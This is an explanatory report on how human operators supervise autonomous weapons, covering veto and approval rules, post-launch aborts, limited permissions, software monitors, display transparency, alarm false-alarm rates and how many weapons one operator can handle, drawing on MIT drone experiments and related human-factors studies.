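Operators' behaviour varies, so it matters how they use a veto when they have other work. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a study for Boeing, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Each of their 12 participants supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine participants were military officers or members of an officer training corps, and nine had some flying experience. None had worked with drones other than hobby aircraft.

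After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant ran two 30-minute sessions, each with 19 targets. The drones flew and navigated by themselves. In the slow session, seven unplanned events, such as a new target or a failed drone, forced the participant to change the plan. The fast session had 13 such events, some in bursts of two or three within a minute.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of three, and each group worked with a different level of automation:

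- **Manual.** A table listed where each drone had to be and when. The participant armed and fired every weapon.
- **Passive.** A coloured timeline replaced the table. The participant still armed and fired.
- **Active.** The timeline also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and the software recommended delaying particular targets to spread the work.
- **Super active.** The software armed and fired by itself, and the participant had a veto.

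The veto appeared as a small box beside the drone's timeline, up to 30 seconds before each arming and again before each firing. The box was yellow for arming and red for firing, and showed the target and a countdown. An operator who missed the first box could still use the second. Mitchell and colleagues did not include approval (level 5) among the four levels they tested because they thought it too similar to veto (level 6), so their experiment cannot show which of the two is safer.

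The veto group had the highest overall performance score, which ran from 0 to 1,000 and rewarded participants mainly for destroying the right targets on time. In the fast session, however, it did significantly better only than the active group, and in the slow session no levels differed significantly. The veto group's drones also spent the least time waiting for a person to act. This is partly to be expected, because the software fired on time.

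The finding that the veto group understood the current situation best is open to similar doubt. The researchers rated understanding partly by how long drones loitered at their targets because the participant had lost track of the drones. A drone that fires without being told to rarely loiters, so the ratings partly reflected the software's work. The veto group was no better than the others at anticipating what would happen next.

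In the later paper, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell attribute the scores for understanding to questions that participants answered in a chat window. The 2005 report gives the same statistics for the researchers' own ratings, and explains that the team had dropped the chat questions because the two measures disagreed. The finding is therefore weaker than the later paper suggests.

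#### Eight wrong firings

Participants occasionally received a red message, with an audible alert, that headquarters had withdrawn permission to destroy a target. Destroying it anyway counted as a critical error. The report's summary describes the targets destroyed in this way as friendly, but in the simulation they were simply targets that participants were no longer allowed to destroy. Each participant nominally had three opportunities for this error in the fast session and two in the slow one.

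Seven such errors occurred in the fast session, or roughly one in five opportunities, and one occurred in the slow session, or roughly one in 24. The difference was statistically significant.

The experiment is decent evidence that a faster tempo causes wrong attacks, but only weak evidence that a veto does. The summary highlights the veto group's greater number of catastrophic errors, but in the later chapters the manual group made the most, followed by the veto group, with the passive and active groups tied for the fewest. The differences between these levels of automation were far from statistically significant (p = 0.88). With only eight errors among 12 people, a few errors by one participant can change the order.

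Mitchell and colleagues give different explanations for the errors of the two worse groups. They suggest that the veto group became complacent and left arming and firing to the computer. Cummings and Mitchell later call this a possible case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposals without checking them enough. The manual group had settled into a routine of scanning the screens and had to break out of it, often with little time between the message and the planned attack.

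Designers can learn more from how participants cancelled attacks than from the error counts. Those in the veto group correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto box only five times. In most of the other cases they deleted the target from the drone's route, which took more steps but left no attack to veto. A console with only a veto box would have removed the method they used most.

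#### The display that predicted overload

The active group did worst, which the researchers had not expected. Its display showed busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and participants could ask headquarters to delay a target. The simulator granted a request made *t* seconds before the deadline with probability 1 − e^(−t/450), or about 12% at one minute, 49% at five minutes and 86% at fifteen. Participants knew only that earlier requests were more likely to succeed.

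In the fast session, the active group averaged 27 requests per participant, the most of any group. They tried to improve the whole schedule while drones waited for attention, and kept requesting delays they had almost no chance of getting. According to Cummings and Mitchell, they also treated a bottleneck predicted for 10 or 15 minutes ahead as if it were as certain as one in the next five. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be specific to this display, since it showed no uncertainty and did not limit how many problem areas it highlighted.

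Across all groups, at least one drone was waiting for attention during an average of almost six minutes of each half-hour session. Most of that waiting, 63% in the slow session and 72% in the fast one, happened because the participant had not noticed that a drone needed anything. Longer waits of this kind, which a quicker button would have done little to shorten, correlated with lower scores (−0.89).

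#### Other evidence on approval and veto

Earlier experiments by Heath Ruff and colleagues, summarised by Mitchell and colleagues, compared approval with veto directly. In 2002, with one, two or four drones per person, approval gave the best performance and situation awareness. In 2004 the same laboratory found no difference in performance. When it then shortened the time allowed for a veto, workload rose and performance fell.

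Ruff's participants also used the veto in a way its designers had not intended. When the software announced an action, they tended to carry it out themselves before the countdown ended, which in effect turned veto back into approval. A test that compares the two rules may therefore show no difference because people use them alike, at least while they have time to spare.

Cummings and Mitchell conclude that veto may be unsuitable where a mistaken action would have severe consequences, as in releasing a weapon, and may suit reconnaissance better. Their paper analyses the same 12 people as the 2005 report, so it does not replicate the result. The conclusion is sensible for a drone attacking fixed targets on a schedule, but the eight errors support it less than the fact that, under veto, the attack goes ahead if the operator says nothing. The same reasoning can favour veto for a ship that could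 be destroyed within seconds, because its defences would fire even if the operator did not respond in time.

### Abort after launch

An abort is an order to stop an attack already under way. The weapon sends the operator video, or at least its position, and breaks off if the operator orders it to. As with a veto, the attack continues unless the operator acts in time, and the time available is the weapon's flight time.

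Several weapons let the operator call off or redirect an attack after launch. AeroVironment, the American maker of the small Switchblade 300 loitering munition, advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator call off an attack and try again. The Israeli Harop can break off its dive and return to circling. Some versions of Israel's Spike missile send video back to the gunner, who can steer the missile elsewhere. Laser-guided missiles such as the Hellfire fly towards a laser spot on the target, and the crew can divert them by moving the spot to empty ground.

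A person normally chooses the target for these weapons, but the same kind of abort would work on a weapon that had chosen its own target, as long as it kept its link to the operator. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 that most loitering munitions were meant to work under supervision. Some carry sensors and radios that let the user watch and intervene. With others, the user watches the weapon and the area around it through a separate surveillance system, which can show things outside the weapon's own field of view, such as a school bus.

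After an abort order, a munition with an engine and enough height can climb and circle, but a gliding bomb has to come down, so its crew needs a patch of empty ground within reach, preferably one they chose before launch. Disarming the warhead reduces the damage, but several kilograms of metal still hit at high speed. A later order leaves fewer of these options, and an abort shortly before impact may only move the impact from one street to the next.

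The abort control should be simple. An "are you sure?" message makes sense before an attack but wastes seconds before an abort, and the operator can usually repeat an attack that was stopped by mistake. If several weapons are in the air, the operator needs one control that stops the selected weapon and another that stops them all, because finding the right weapon in a list takes time. The weapon should also confirm that it has broken off the attack, so that the operator knows whether to warn people on the ground.

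### Limited permission and renewal

With limited permission, a person authorises attacks in advance but sets limits on them. A commander might permit a munition to attack missile launchers inside a square five kilometres on each side, for 20 minutes, at most twice. Within those limits, the weapon can attack without requesting approval, even if the operator says nothing. Once it reaches any limit, it stops attacking until someone renews the permission.

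According to Boulanin and colleagues, every autonomous weapon that existed in 2020 let a person limit where, when and for how long it could operate, and what types of target it could attack.

The bounds work best together. Suppose a munition cruises at 100 kilometres per hour and the only bound is its flight time. After 10 minutes it could be anywhere in a circle of about 870 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the circle covers about 3,500 square kilometres, so doubling the time quadruples the area in which somebody needs to know who is on the roads.

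The 2012 version of the US directive required only a time limit. Scharre (2023), of the Washington research institute CNAS, points out that the 2023 version added a geographic limit and left room for other constraints. The revision also softened the wording, so that testing and training no longer have to "ensure" that weapons stay within these limits, only to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

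Unlike the other bounds, a cap on the number of attacks limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake, though it doesn't make the first mistake less likely. Software tends to repeat its mistakes. If it takes one tractor for a missile launcher, it will probably do the same with every tractor of that model, and a village may have several. With a cap of two, a person has to look at the results before a third attack.

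Designers also need a rule for permission that expires during an attack. The MIT simulator sensibly blocked any firing that the drone could not finish before its 20-second firing window closed. By the same logic, a munition with 15 seconds of permission left should not begin a 20-second dive.

Renewal lets a person take new information into account, but it is usually where the method weakens. The Department of Defense does not specify what an operator must know before giving the "additional operator input" that lets a weapon continue. A renewal screen with just a "continue?" prompt encourages the operator to approve quickly. A better screen shows what the weapon has attacked, what it hit and what has changed in the area since the last permission, and requires the operator to enter new bounds from scratch. That takes perhaps a minute. An operator with four weapons and a renewal every five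 minutes for each would face 48 renewals an hour, which would take up most of the hour, so the interval has to be long enough for the operator to think about each one.

### A software monitor that holds fire

The weapon's targeting software could check the limits of a permission itself, but a fault in that software might also disable the check. A software monitor is a separate program that receives the weapon's position, the time and the proposed target, compares them with the permission, and blocks the firing circuit if any of them doesn't match. It then shows the operator the reason. If the monitor crashes, the weapon should hold fire.

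Such a program can be short and simple, which makes it much easier to test than software that recognises vehicles in video. Boulanin and colleagues report that some existing weapons have fail-safes of this general kind, which switch the weapon off, destroy it or cancel its mission when it gets into a situation beyond its programming.

Position and time are the easiest things for a monitor to check. But if the monitor gets its position from the weapon's own satellite receiver, an enemy who feeds that receiver false signals gives both the monitor and the program it checks a false position. With a second source, such as motion sensors that estimate how far the weapon has travelled, the monitor can compare the two positions and stop the weapon from firing if they differ by more than a set distance.

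Speed can reveal some misidentifications. A monitor on a ship's gun could block the gun from firing at anything slower than 150 metres per second. This would protect a helicopter flying at 70 metres per second but not a friendly jet at 250. It would also protect a slow enemy drone, so the crew would need a way to change the limit.

Recognition software usually gives each identification a confidence score, and the monitor can block attacks when the score is below, say, 0.9. This does not stop attacks based on wrong identifications with high scores, which can occur when an object is unlike any in the software's training images. A score of 0.9 is informative only if testers have shown that about nine in ten identifications with that score are correct in terrain and weather like those of the mission.

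Matching a person to a target profile cannot establish whether that person is a civilian. A profile can include heat, weight, density, speed, radio emissions and shape, and a farmer with a rifle may match a soldier's profile perfectly. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the law protects people according to what they do, which can change quickly. It becomes unlawful to attack a soldier when he drops his rifle and raises his hands to surrender, even though his temperature and weight stay the same.

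A monitor can use rough substitutes, such as holding fire whenever it detects a person within 50 metres of a vehicle, or whenever the target is on a list of schools and hospitals that planners marked on the map beforehand. These rules are useful, but they depend on sensors that can detect people and on a map that is still correct, and the map won't show that a family moved into an abandoned factory the day before.

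The MIT experiment shows the same weakness. At every level of automation, the simulator allowed a drone to fire only if it was at its assigned target, armed and within the permitted time. All eight wrong firings met those conditions. The order withdrawing the target had arrived as a text message to the participant, and the software kept treating the target as valid until someone removed it from the plan. If headquarters had also sent the withdrawal to the monitor, the monitor could have blocked the attack while the participant was busy. It makes little sense to depend on a person to retype a stop order that is already in digital form.

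### Combining the options

Few designers would rely on one of these options alone, because they fail in different ways.

| Option | Speed | Operator's workload | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Each attack waits for an answer | High, with one decision per target | The target escapes, or the operator says yes by habit |
| Veto | Each attack waits for the countdown at most | Few actions, but every notice needs checking in time | A wrong attack goes ahead while the operator is busy |
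| Abort | Adds no delay | High during each flight | The order comes too late, or the weapon has nowhere safe to go |
| Limited permission | Adds no delay until it expires | Low between renewals | The weapon attacks a wrong target inside the limits, or the operator renews by habit |
| Software monitor | Adds a fraction of a second | Low unless it often holds fire wrongly | A wrong target passes every check |

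A munition that searches for missile launchers could use four kinds of control. The commander grants permission for an area, a time and two attacks, and a monitor enforces those limits. The operator must approve each launcher the munition finds before it attacks, and can still abort during the dive. A ship's gun would instead need permission for one arc of sky, a monitor that blocks fire into the corridor where friendly aircraft fly, and a veto period of as many seconds as the threat allows.

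With the munition, ten seconds of distraction before the operator approves an attack prevent it, but the same distraction after approval may use up the only time in which the operator could abort. The operator therefore needs to stay attentive after approving, and the display should mark the change clearly.

The combined protection of several layers is also easy to overestimate, because their failures are rarely independent. If they were, a veto that catches 80% of wrong attacks and an abort that catches 50% on its own would together stop 90%. But an operator who mistook a bus for a launcher at the veto will probably make the same mistake during the dive. A second person, or a monitor with its own sensors, adds more protection than a second button for the same operator.

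When these controls are combined, an order to stop should take priority over any conflicting order, whether it comes from the operator, the commander or the monitor. Nobody should be able to switch from approval to veto unnoticed, because the system would then treat an unanswered message as permission rather than refusal. The system could make the switch only after the commander confirms it, then announce it to everyone at the consoles and return to approval after ten minutes unless the commander extends the change.

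## What the operator is shown and when an alarm sounds

A veto or an abort works only if the operator notices that something needs attention, and participants in the MIT experiment often didn't. A good display gives the operator a reason to act, and an alarm can draw attention to it, but displays and alarms can also mislead.

### What the display needs to show

To judge an engagement, an operator needs six pieces of information. A display can leave out any one of them and still look complete.

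| Information | Likely error without it |
|---|---|
| The weapon's mode | The operator thinks the weapon is waiting for approval and says nothing, but it is in veto mode and attacks |
| The target, and why the weapon chose it | The operator accepts the label "missile" without knowing that it rests on speed and course alone |
| The software's confidence | The operator checks a doubtful identification no more carefully than a near-certain one |
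| Who else is nearby | The operator confirms that the lorry is the right lorry and misses the bus beside it |
| The time left to intervene | The operator is still checking when the window closes, or aborts a good attack for fear of being late |
| Whether the weapon received an abort order | The operator assumes the attack has stopped and turns to something else |

The clock should count down to the last moment at which an abort still works. The munition in the earlier example cannot pull up in its last 3 seconds, so a clock that counted down to impact would still show 3 seconds when it was already too late to abort.

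Empty space on a map can mean that a camera has searched the area around the target and found nobody, or that no camera has looked. Shading the ground that no sensor has covered in the past minute would distinguish the two cases. Operators also need to be able to look for themselves. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute UNIDIR, cites studies of reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about pointing the camera at the right place and were happy to let software steer the drone.

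An abort order works only if the operator's station sends it, the weapon receives it, and the weapon turns away. An "abort" light that comes on as soon as the operator presses the button confirms only that the station sent the order. If a jammer near the target blocked the order, the operator would see the light while the weapon kept diving. The display should therefore show "sent", "received" and "broken off" separately.

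### Perceiving, comprehending and predicting

Situation awareness is the term researchers use for an operator's grasp of all this. The standard account, which the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995, has three levels, each of which depends on the one before. The operator perceives the things that matter, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next.

Suppose a ship's gun has misclassified the ship's own helicopter as a missile. An operator who perceives the situation sees a track 5 kilometres away, closing at 70 metres per second. An operator who comprehends it knows that the track is the returning helicopter and that the gun has classified it as a threat. An operator who can predict what will happen next knows that the gun will open fire in 50 seconds, when the helicopter is 1.5 kilometres away.

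Endsley's levels describe what the operator knows. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets out what a display should provide to support each level. In the report, an "agent" is a robot or program that pursues goals by itself, and "transparency" is how well its display lets an operator understand its intentions, performance, plans and reasoning.

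| The operator's task | What the display provides | Example for the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The agent's state, goals and proposed action | "Automatic mode. Tracking object 14. Will fire." |
| Comprehend | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | "Speed and course fit a missile. No transponder reply." |
| Predict | Expected outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | "Opens fire in 50 seconds. Identification doubtful." |

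Unlike Endsley's levels, these don't have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. A crew with 4 seconds could hardly read more. But in this example, leaving out the reasons would hide the missing transponder reply, which is the line most likely to make an officer think of a helicopter with a broken transponder.

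On this account, transparency is meant to match the operator's trust to the machine's reliability. An operator who learns how an unreliable system works should trust it less. Chen and colleagues call it misuse when the operator accepts a wrong proposal and disuse when the operator overrides a right one. A good display should reduce both, but only reducing misuse leads to fewer wrong engagements.

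The model covers only what the agent knows, and this limit matters a great deal for weapons. If a munition's camera never picked up a bus, even a perfect account of the software's reasoning will leave the bus out. Information about who is nearby has to come at least partly from another source.

### Whether reasons and confidence help operators correct mistakes

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports the most useful experiment on this question, and its results are discouraging. In it, 131 undergraduates each made 200 decisions about which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Software recommended one of them and was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

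For half of the decisions, the display showed little more than how heavily the software weighed travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed the software's calculations, including which conditions, such as rain, it had adjusted for and by how much. When the software was wrong, the mistake was visible in these calculations as a missing condition or a wrong number.

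When participants could see the calculations, they accepted more of the right recommendations, a moderate to large improvement of 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations. They also decided faster and reported less workload and more trust. But they rejected no more of the wrong recommendations, and they became more likely to agree with the software in general. An operator who behaved this way would let more right attacks go ahead and stop no more wrong ones. Earlier experiments with similar tasks had found the same increase in agreement. In one, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more information rejected fewer wrong recommendations.

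About half of the students also saw a confidence label on each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that the software was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels made no overall difference, because students rejected more recommendations, both right and wrong, when the label was "somewhat confident", and fewer of both when it was "highly confident".

This is partly because even a "somewhat confident" recommendation was right more often than not, so the label alone never justified rejecting one. And since the two labels were equally common, a fifth of the wrong recommendations carried the higher label. In McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the confidence display were less likely to follow bad advice, though some rejected all low-confidence advice,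 including the good.

A confidence label seems to help most when "low" means "probably wrong", but few weapons could provide such a label. If a weapon is wrong once in 200 engagements, and ten times as often on targets labelled "low", it would still be right on 95% of those targets.

Other experiments had better results. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several, including one by Mercado and colleagues in which students chose between plans for uncrewed vehicles defending a base. The students were best at accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones when the display showed reasons, predictions and uncertainty together, and they took no longer to decide. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment, people again performed best with the most information, but they were slower. Helldin and colleagues studied the task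 closest to supervising a weapon, in which operators classified targets with software assistance. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped the operators classify more targets correctly, but it also slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

More detail can also undo the benefit. The same review describes an experiment in which participants guided a convoy while software suggested changes of route. When the software gave a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", participants accepted its suggestions less blindly. When it added that the fog report was an hour old, they accepted them about as blindly as when it gave no reason. The fog might have cleared since the report, and the participants had to work out whether it had. An operator needs to know how old an image is, but a picture that turns grey after ten seconds is probably more useful than a time stamp.

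The participants in most of these studies were students with one main task. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target square and managed fuel, all at the same time, while software took over or offered to take over some of the work. When the display showed the software's state and reasons, the aviators' workload rose, and they understood and predicted the situation less well. Both effects were large (η² of 0.35 and 0.29, where 0.14 counts as large). Their trust did not change significantly.

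Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such information by default and showing it on demand or in selected phases of a mission. The reasons displayed in their experiment concerned the aviators' own workload, so the results tell us more about how much a busy person can read than about whether operators should be shown why a weapon chose a target. Showing reasons on demand may not help, either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much information to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting.

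*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment with a similar vehicle task, in which participants were less accurate when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Showing them the software's reasoning improved accuracy but did not make up for having less time. A veto with a 15-second countdown is close to the 12-second condition.

When Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically, the results did not support the conclusion that transparency, or showing the system's reasons, improves performance on average. Professionals may gain more than students when the information suits their task. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, studied 34 ship's navigators working with displays from a collision-avoidance system. The related dissertation, *Agent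 Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and performance but not on workload.

It still makes sense to show reasons where the operator has time to read them, since some errors are impossible to spot without them. But a designer shouldn't assume that the operator will catch a mistake just because it is visible on the screen.

### Explaining software that learned from examples

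An older weapon can show the operator the actual reasons for its decisions, because engineers wrote its rules. If a gun's computer treats an object as a threat because it is fast and heading for the ship, the display can show that. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples, such as thousands of pictures of missile launchers, and stores them as a mass of numbers that even its developers may not be able to interpret. Puscas points out that models that are easier to explain are generally much less powerful.

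A second program can estimate the software's reasons from outside. LIME, a popular method, changes the input slightly, measures how the output changes and lists the features that mattered most. If the software labels a vehicle as a launcher, LIME might blank out one patch of the picture at a time and find that the label depended mainly on the long tube on the roof. This would help an operator who can see that the tube is a ladder on a fire engine. But LIME can be unreliable, as Puscas notes, and an operator has no easy way to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

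Puscas lists other difficulties. Most of these tools make sense mainly to machine-learning experts. People interpret the same explanation differently, and a persuasive one can stop them from checking further. Reading explanations also adds to the operator's workload in intense combat. She considers information shown in real time more valuable during an operation than explanations produced afterward. Detailed explanations are probably best kept for the debriefing, when a crew has time to learn what kinds of object confuse the software.

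A single percentage is not enough. Puscas discusses a display that gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. The operator still has to judge whether that is high enough to attack, and may not know what the other 13% stands for. Designers also have to choose whether the screen shows "87% certain" or "13% uncertain", which are equivalent but may not feel that way. If the figure is accurate, an operator who approved every such target would attack about 13 wrong ones in every 100, which sounds far more alarming. The display could also name the alternative, as in "Launcher 87%, fire engine 11%", so that the operator knows what to look for.

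If the software keeps learning in the field, operators trained on last month's version may misjudge how this month's will behave. Freezing the software during a deployment would avoid this, but it would also slow adaptation to new camouflage or decoys.

US policy requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but Puscas warns against assuming that these must be simple. Many specialists she cites argue that a simple interface only hides a system's complexity from its users. A green box around a target is easy to read, but it does not show how certain the identification was, what the software compared the target with, or what it did not examine.

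### Alerts that the operator can feel

Most of this information competes for the operator's visual attention. A vibration on the skin is one way to avoid this. Wang, Xing and colleagues tested it at Cranfield University in Britain (*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, 2026). Their 18 participants monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone, not weapons. The participants were postgraduate students and research staff, nine women and nine men, aged 24 to 35.

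In each trial the vehicle travelled by itself for about ten seconds. A tone then sounded, and up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away. They could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants watched four camera views, wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors that indicated where each hazard was, or had both. With the vest alone, the screens were off. Each participant did three trials with each of the six combinations of vehicle and interface, 18 in all. After each trial they reported the hazards and rated their own awareness and workload.

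| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Awareness, drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Workload, car | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Workload, drone | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

Participants rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, with or without screens, than with screens alone. On the understanding part of the rating, only the vest and screens together were significantly better than screens alone. The vest did not significantly change participants' workload. The drone was harder to monitor than the car in every condition.

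Surprisingly, people felt more aware of the drone's surroundings with blank screens than with four camera views. The vest indicated each hazard directly, whereas participants had to search the camera views, so they may just have felt more confident with the vest. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison that linked this type of rating to operators' confidence. They also asked participants for the number, position and order of the hazards, but do not report how often the answers were right.

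Every trial included a hazard, announced by a tone, and there were no false alarms. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond to a vest that has already given many false alarms. A cautious application to weapons could use a buzz on the left shoulder to direct the operator's attention to the weapon on the left, but the screen would still have to show whether that weapon's target is a missile or a helicopter.

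### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one engagement in 200 is wrong, and an alarm, perhaps from the software monitor, sounds for 90% of the wrong engagements and 5% of the right ones. In 10,000 engagements, 50 are wrong, and the alarm sounds for 45 of them. It also sounds for 5% of the 9,950 right engagements, which adds about 498 false alarms. Only 45 of about 543 alarms, or 8%, are true.

The alarm is still informative, since the chance that an engagement is wrong is 8% when it sounds, up from 0.5%. But about 11 times in 12, the operator stops what they are doing, checks the target and finds nothing wrong. There is an 18% chance that the first 20 alarms will all be false. After that many false alarms, a sensible operator has learned that the alarm is usually false, and may silence it without checking the target.

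Chen and colleagues use "compliance" to mean acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" to mean taking no precautions while it is silent. They attribute disuse of automation mainly to high rates of false alarms, which in this example would weaken compliance. If operators act on only half of the alarms, they stop 45% of wrong engagements instead of 90%. Reliance is also dangerous. When this alarm is silent, only about one engagement in 1,900 is wrong, so an operator has little incentive to keep checking, and nobody may be looking when the alarm misses a wrong engagement.

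#### Moving the threshold

An alarm of this kind usually gives each engagement a score for how suspicious it looks, and goes off when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more wrong engagements go undetected. The table is based on the assumption that the scores of right and wrong engagements form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, placed so that the second row matches the example.

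| Wrong engagements caught | Right engagements that set it off | Alarms per 10,000 engagements | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 27% | about 2,800 | 2% |
| 90% | 5% | about 540 | 8% |
| 73% | 1% | about 140 | 27% |
| 43% | 0.1% | about 30 | 69% |

Going from the second row to the third avoids about 400 false alarms but misses nine more wrong engagements, or one for every 46 false alarms avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a false alarm. If the operator only has to glance at a picture, 46 glances are a small burden for preventing a wrong attack. If every alarm makes the weapon hold fire, preventing that wrong attack means losing 46 other attacks, and for a ship's gun, holding fire even once could mean losing the ship.

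The less sensitive alarm can stop more wrong engagements if operators act on its warnings more often. Suppose they act on 80% of alarms when a quarter are true, but on 50% when only one in 12 is true. The less sensitive alarm (third row) then stops 58% of wrong engagements, and the more sensitive one (second row) stops 45%. These response rates are invented, so a military would have to measure how often its own operators respond before choosing a threshold.

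A graded alarm uses two thresholds. A red alarm could sound at the highest threshold in the table, and an amber one between that and the threshold in the second row. In 10,000 engagements there would be about 30 red alarms, more than two-thirds of them true, and about 510 amber ones, 5% of them true. The operator could treat red as a reason to stop the attack at once and amber as a reason to look. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people did better with graded alarms than with simple on-off ones in experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey, but that other studies of graded certainty found no benefit. The paper suggests that grading may help mainly when people have a second task, as many weapon operators do.

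Software can also filter the alarms. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) reports interviews with 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles and uses a scale of how much filtering the software does. At one end, people watch all the readings themselves. At the next level, software passes on every abnormal reading. At the level after that, it passes on only a selection, which the operator approves or dismisses. At the fourth level, the software chooses the problems itself, and the operator has a limited time to dismiss them. At the far end, the operator can't review the software's choice. Filtering reduces false alarms, but it can remove a true one without the operator knowing. Cook and Smallman also caution that the operator has to monitor any software that monitors other software.

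Reducing false alarms without missing more wrong engagements takes better information, such as a second sensor or a live feed of friendly aircraft positions. To catch 90% of wrong engagements and have half of its alarms be true, the alarm could sound for only about 0.45% of right engagements, one-eleventh of the rate in the example. Improving the weapon itself makes a smaller share of alarms true. If only one engagement in 2,000 were wrong, the original alarm would still catch 90% of the wrong ones, but fewer than 1% of its alarms would be true.

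## How many weapons one person can supervise

Every alarm, true or false, takes the operator's attention away from the other weapons. This matters little for an operator with one gun, but when an operator with eight munitions in the air checks an alarm from one, the other seven may be choosing targets in the meantime. Militaries want fewer operators per weapon because operators are costly to train and pay, so they need an estimate of how many weapons one person can handle.

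### Fan-out

Researchers working with ground robots proposed an estimate called fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle effectively. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can run without help before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to restore acceptable performance.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

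A robot that runs alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 120/30 + 1 = 5, meaning one operator can supervise five such robots. While one robot runs alone, the operator helps the other four for 30 seconds each, finishing just as the first needs help again.

Real machines don't take turns so neatly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two machines need help at once, one of them has to wait. A machine also waits when the operator has lost track of it and doesn't realise that it needs anything. Both kinds of waiting go into the denominator:

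fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting, the same operator can handle 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3 robots instead of 5. When Cummings and Mitchell added the waiting times from the MIT experiment with four drones, their estimates fell by between 36% (for the veto group) and 67%. Most of that waiting time came from lost awareness.

Switching between machines takes time because the operator has to recall what each one was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell count this time as part of interaction time. They could not measure it separately, since a mouse click shows when a person selected a drone but not when the person understood its situation.

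The formula makes the calculation look easier than it is, because waiting time depends on the number of machines. The more there are, the more often they queue for the operator's attention. A designer therefore can't measure waiting time with three weapons and use the result to justify giving one operator ten. Cummings and Mitchell present their version as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not a prediction.

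Neglect time also means something different for an autonomous weapon. If a munition can search and attack for an hour without help, its neglect time is 3,600 seconds, and with 30 seconds of interaction its fan-out is 121. One person could keep that many munitions working but could not reliably stop their mistakes, because a wrong engagement can begin at any moment in that hour and may leave the operator only seconds to intervene. For monitoring, the useful measure is how often a weapon starts an engagement that someone has to check.

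### The Navy experiment with 16 missiles

The best-known estimate for weapons comes from an experiment that Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that were modelled on the Tomahawk cruise missile and flew and navigated by themselves. The personnel redirected missiles to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, three measures of performance fell significantly, and so did situation awareness. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar decline with 17 aircraft, compared with 10 or 11.

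Later reviews give different limits for this experiment. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) gives a limit of up to 12 missiles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) gives 16 as the most that participants could control before performance declined, but performance had already declined at 16, so 12 is the safer figure.

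Even 12 may be too many for monitoring. The participants were deciding where missiles should go, not watching for one about to hit the wrong target. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini also note that participants under time pressure often redirected a missile that was good enough for the mission when another would have been better. This shortcut is sensible when any of several missiles will do, but an operator who takes it when checking a target may approve an attack on the wrong one, such as a bus.

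### Being busy 70% of the time

Cummings and Guerlain also proposed a threshold that could apply to other systems. Their results suggested that performance falls significantly once an operator's utilisation, the share of time they are busy with tasks, passes 70%.

Suppose each weapon needs 20 seconds of attention every 4 minutes. One weapon takes up 20/240, or about 8%, of the operator's time. Eight weapons take up 67%, just below the threshold, and nine take up 75%. Twelve take up 100%, which leaves no time to answer a radio call, think about a doubtful target or look away from the screen.

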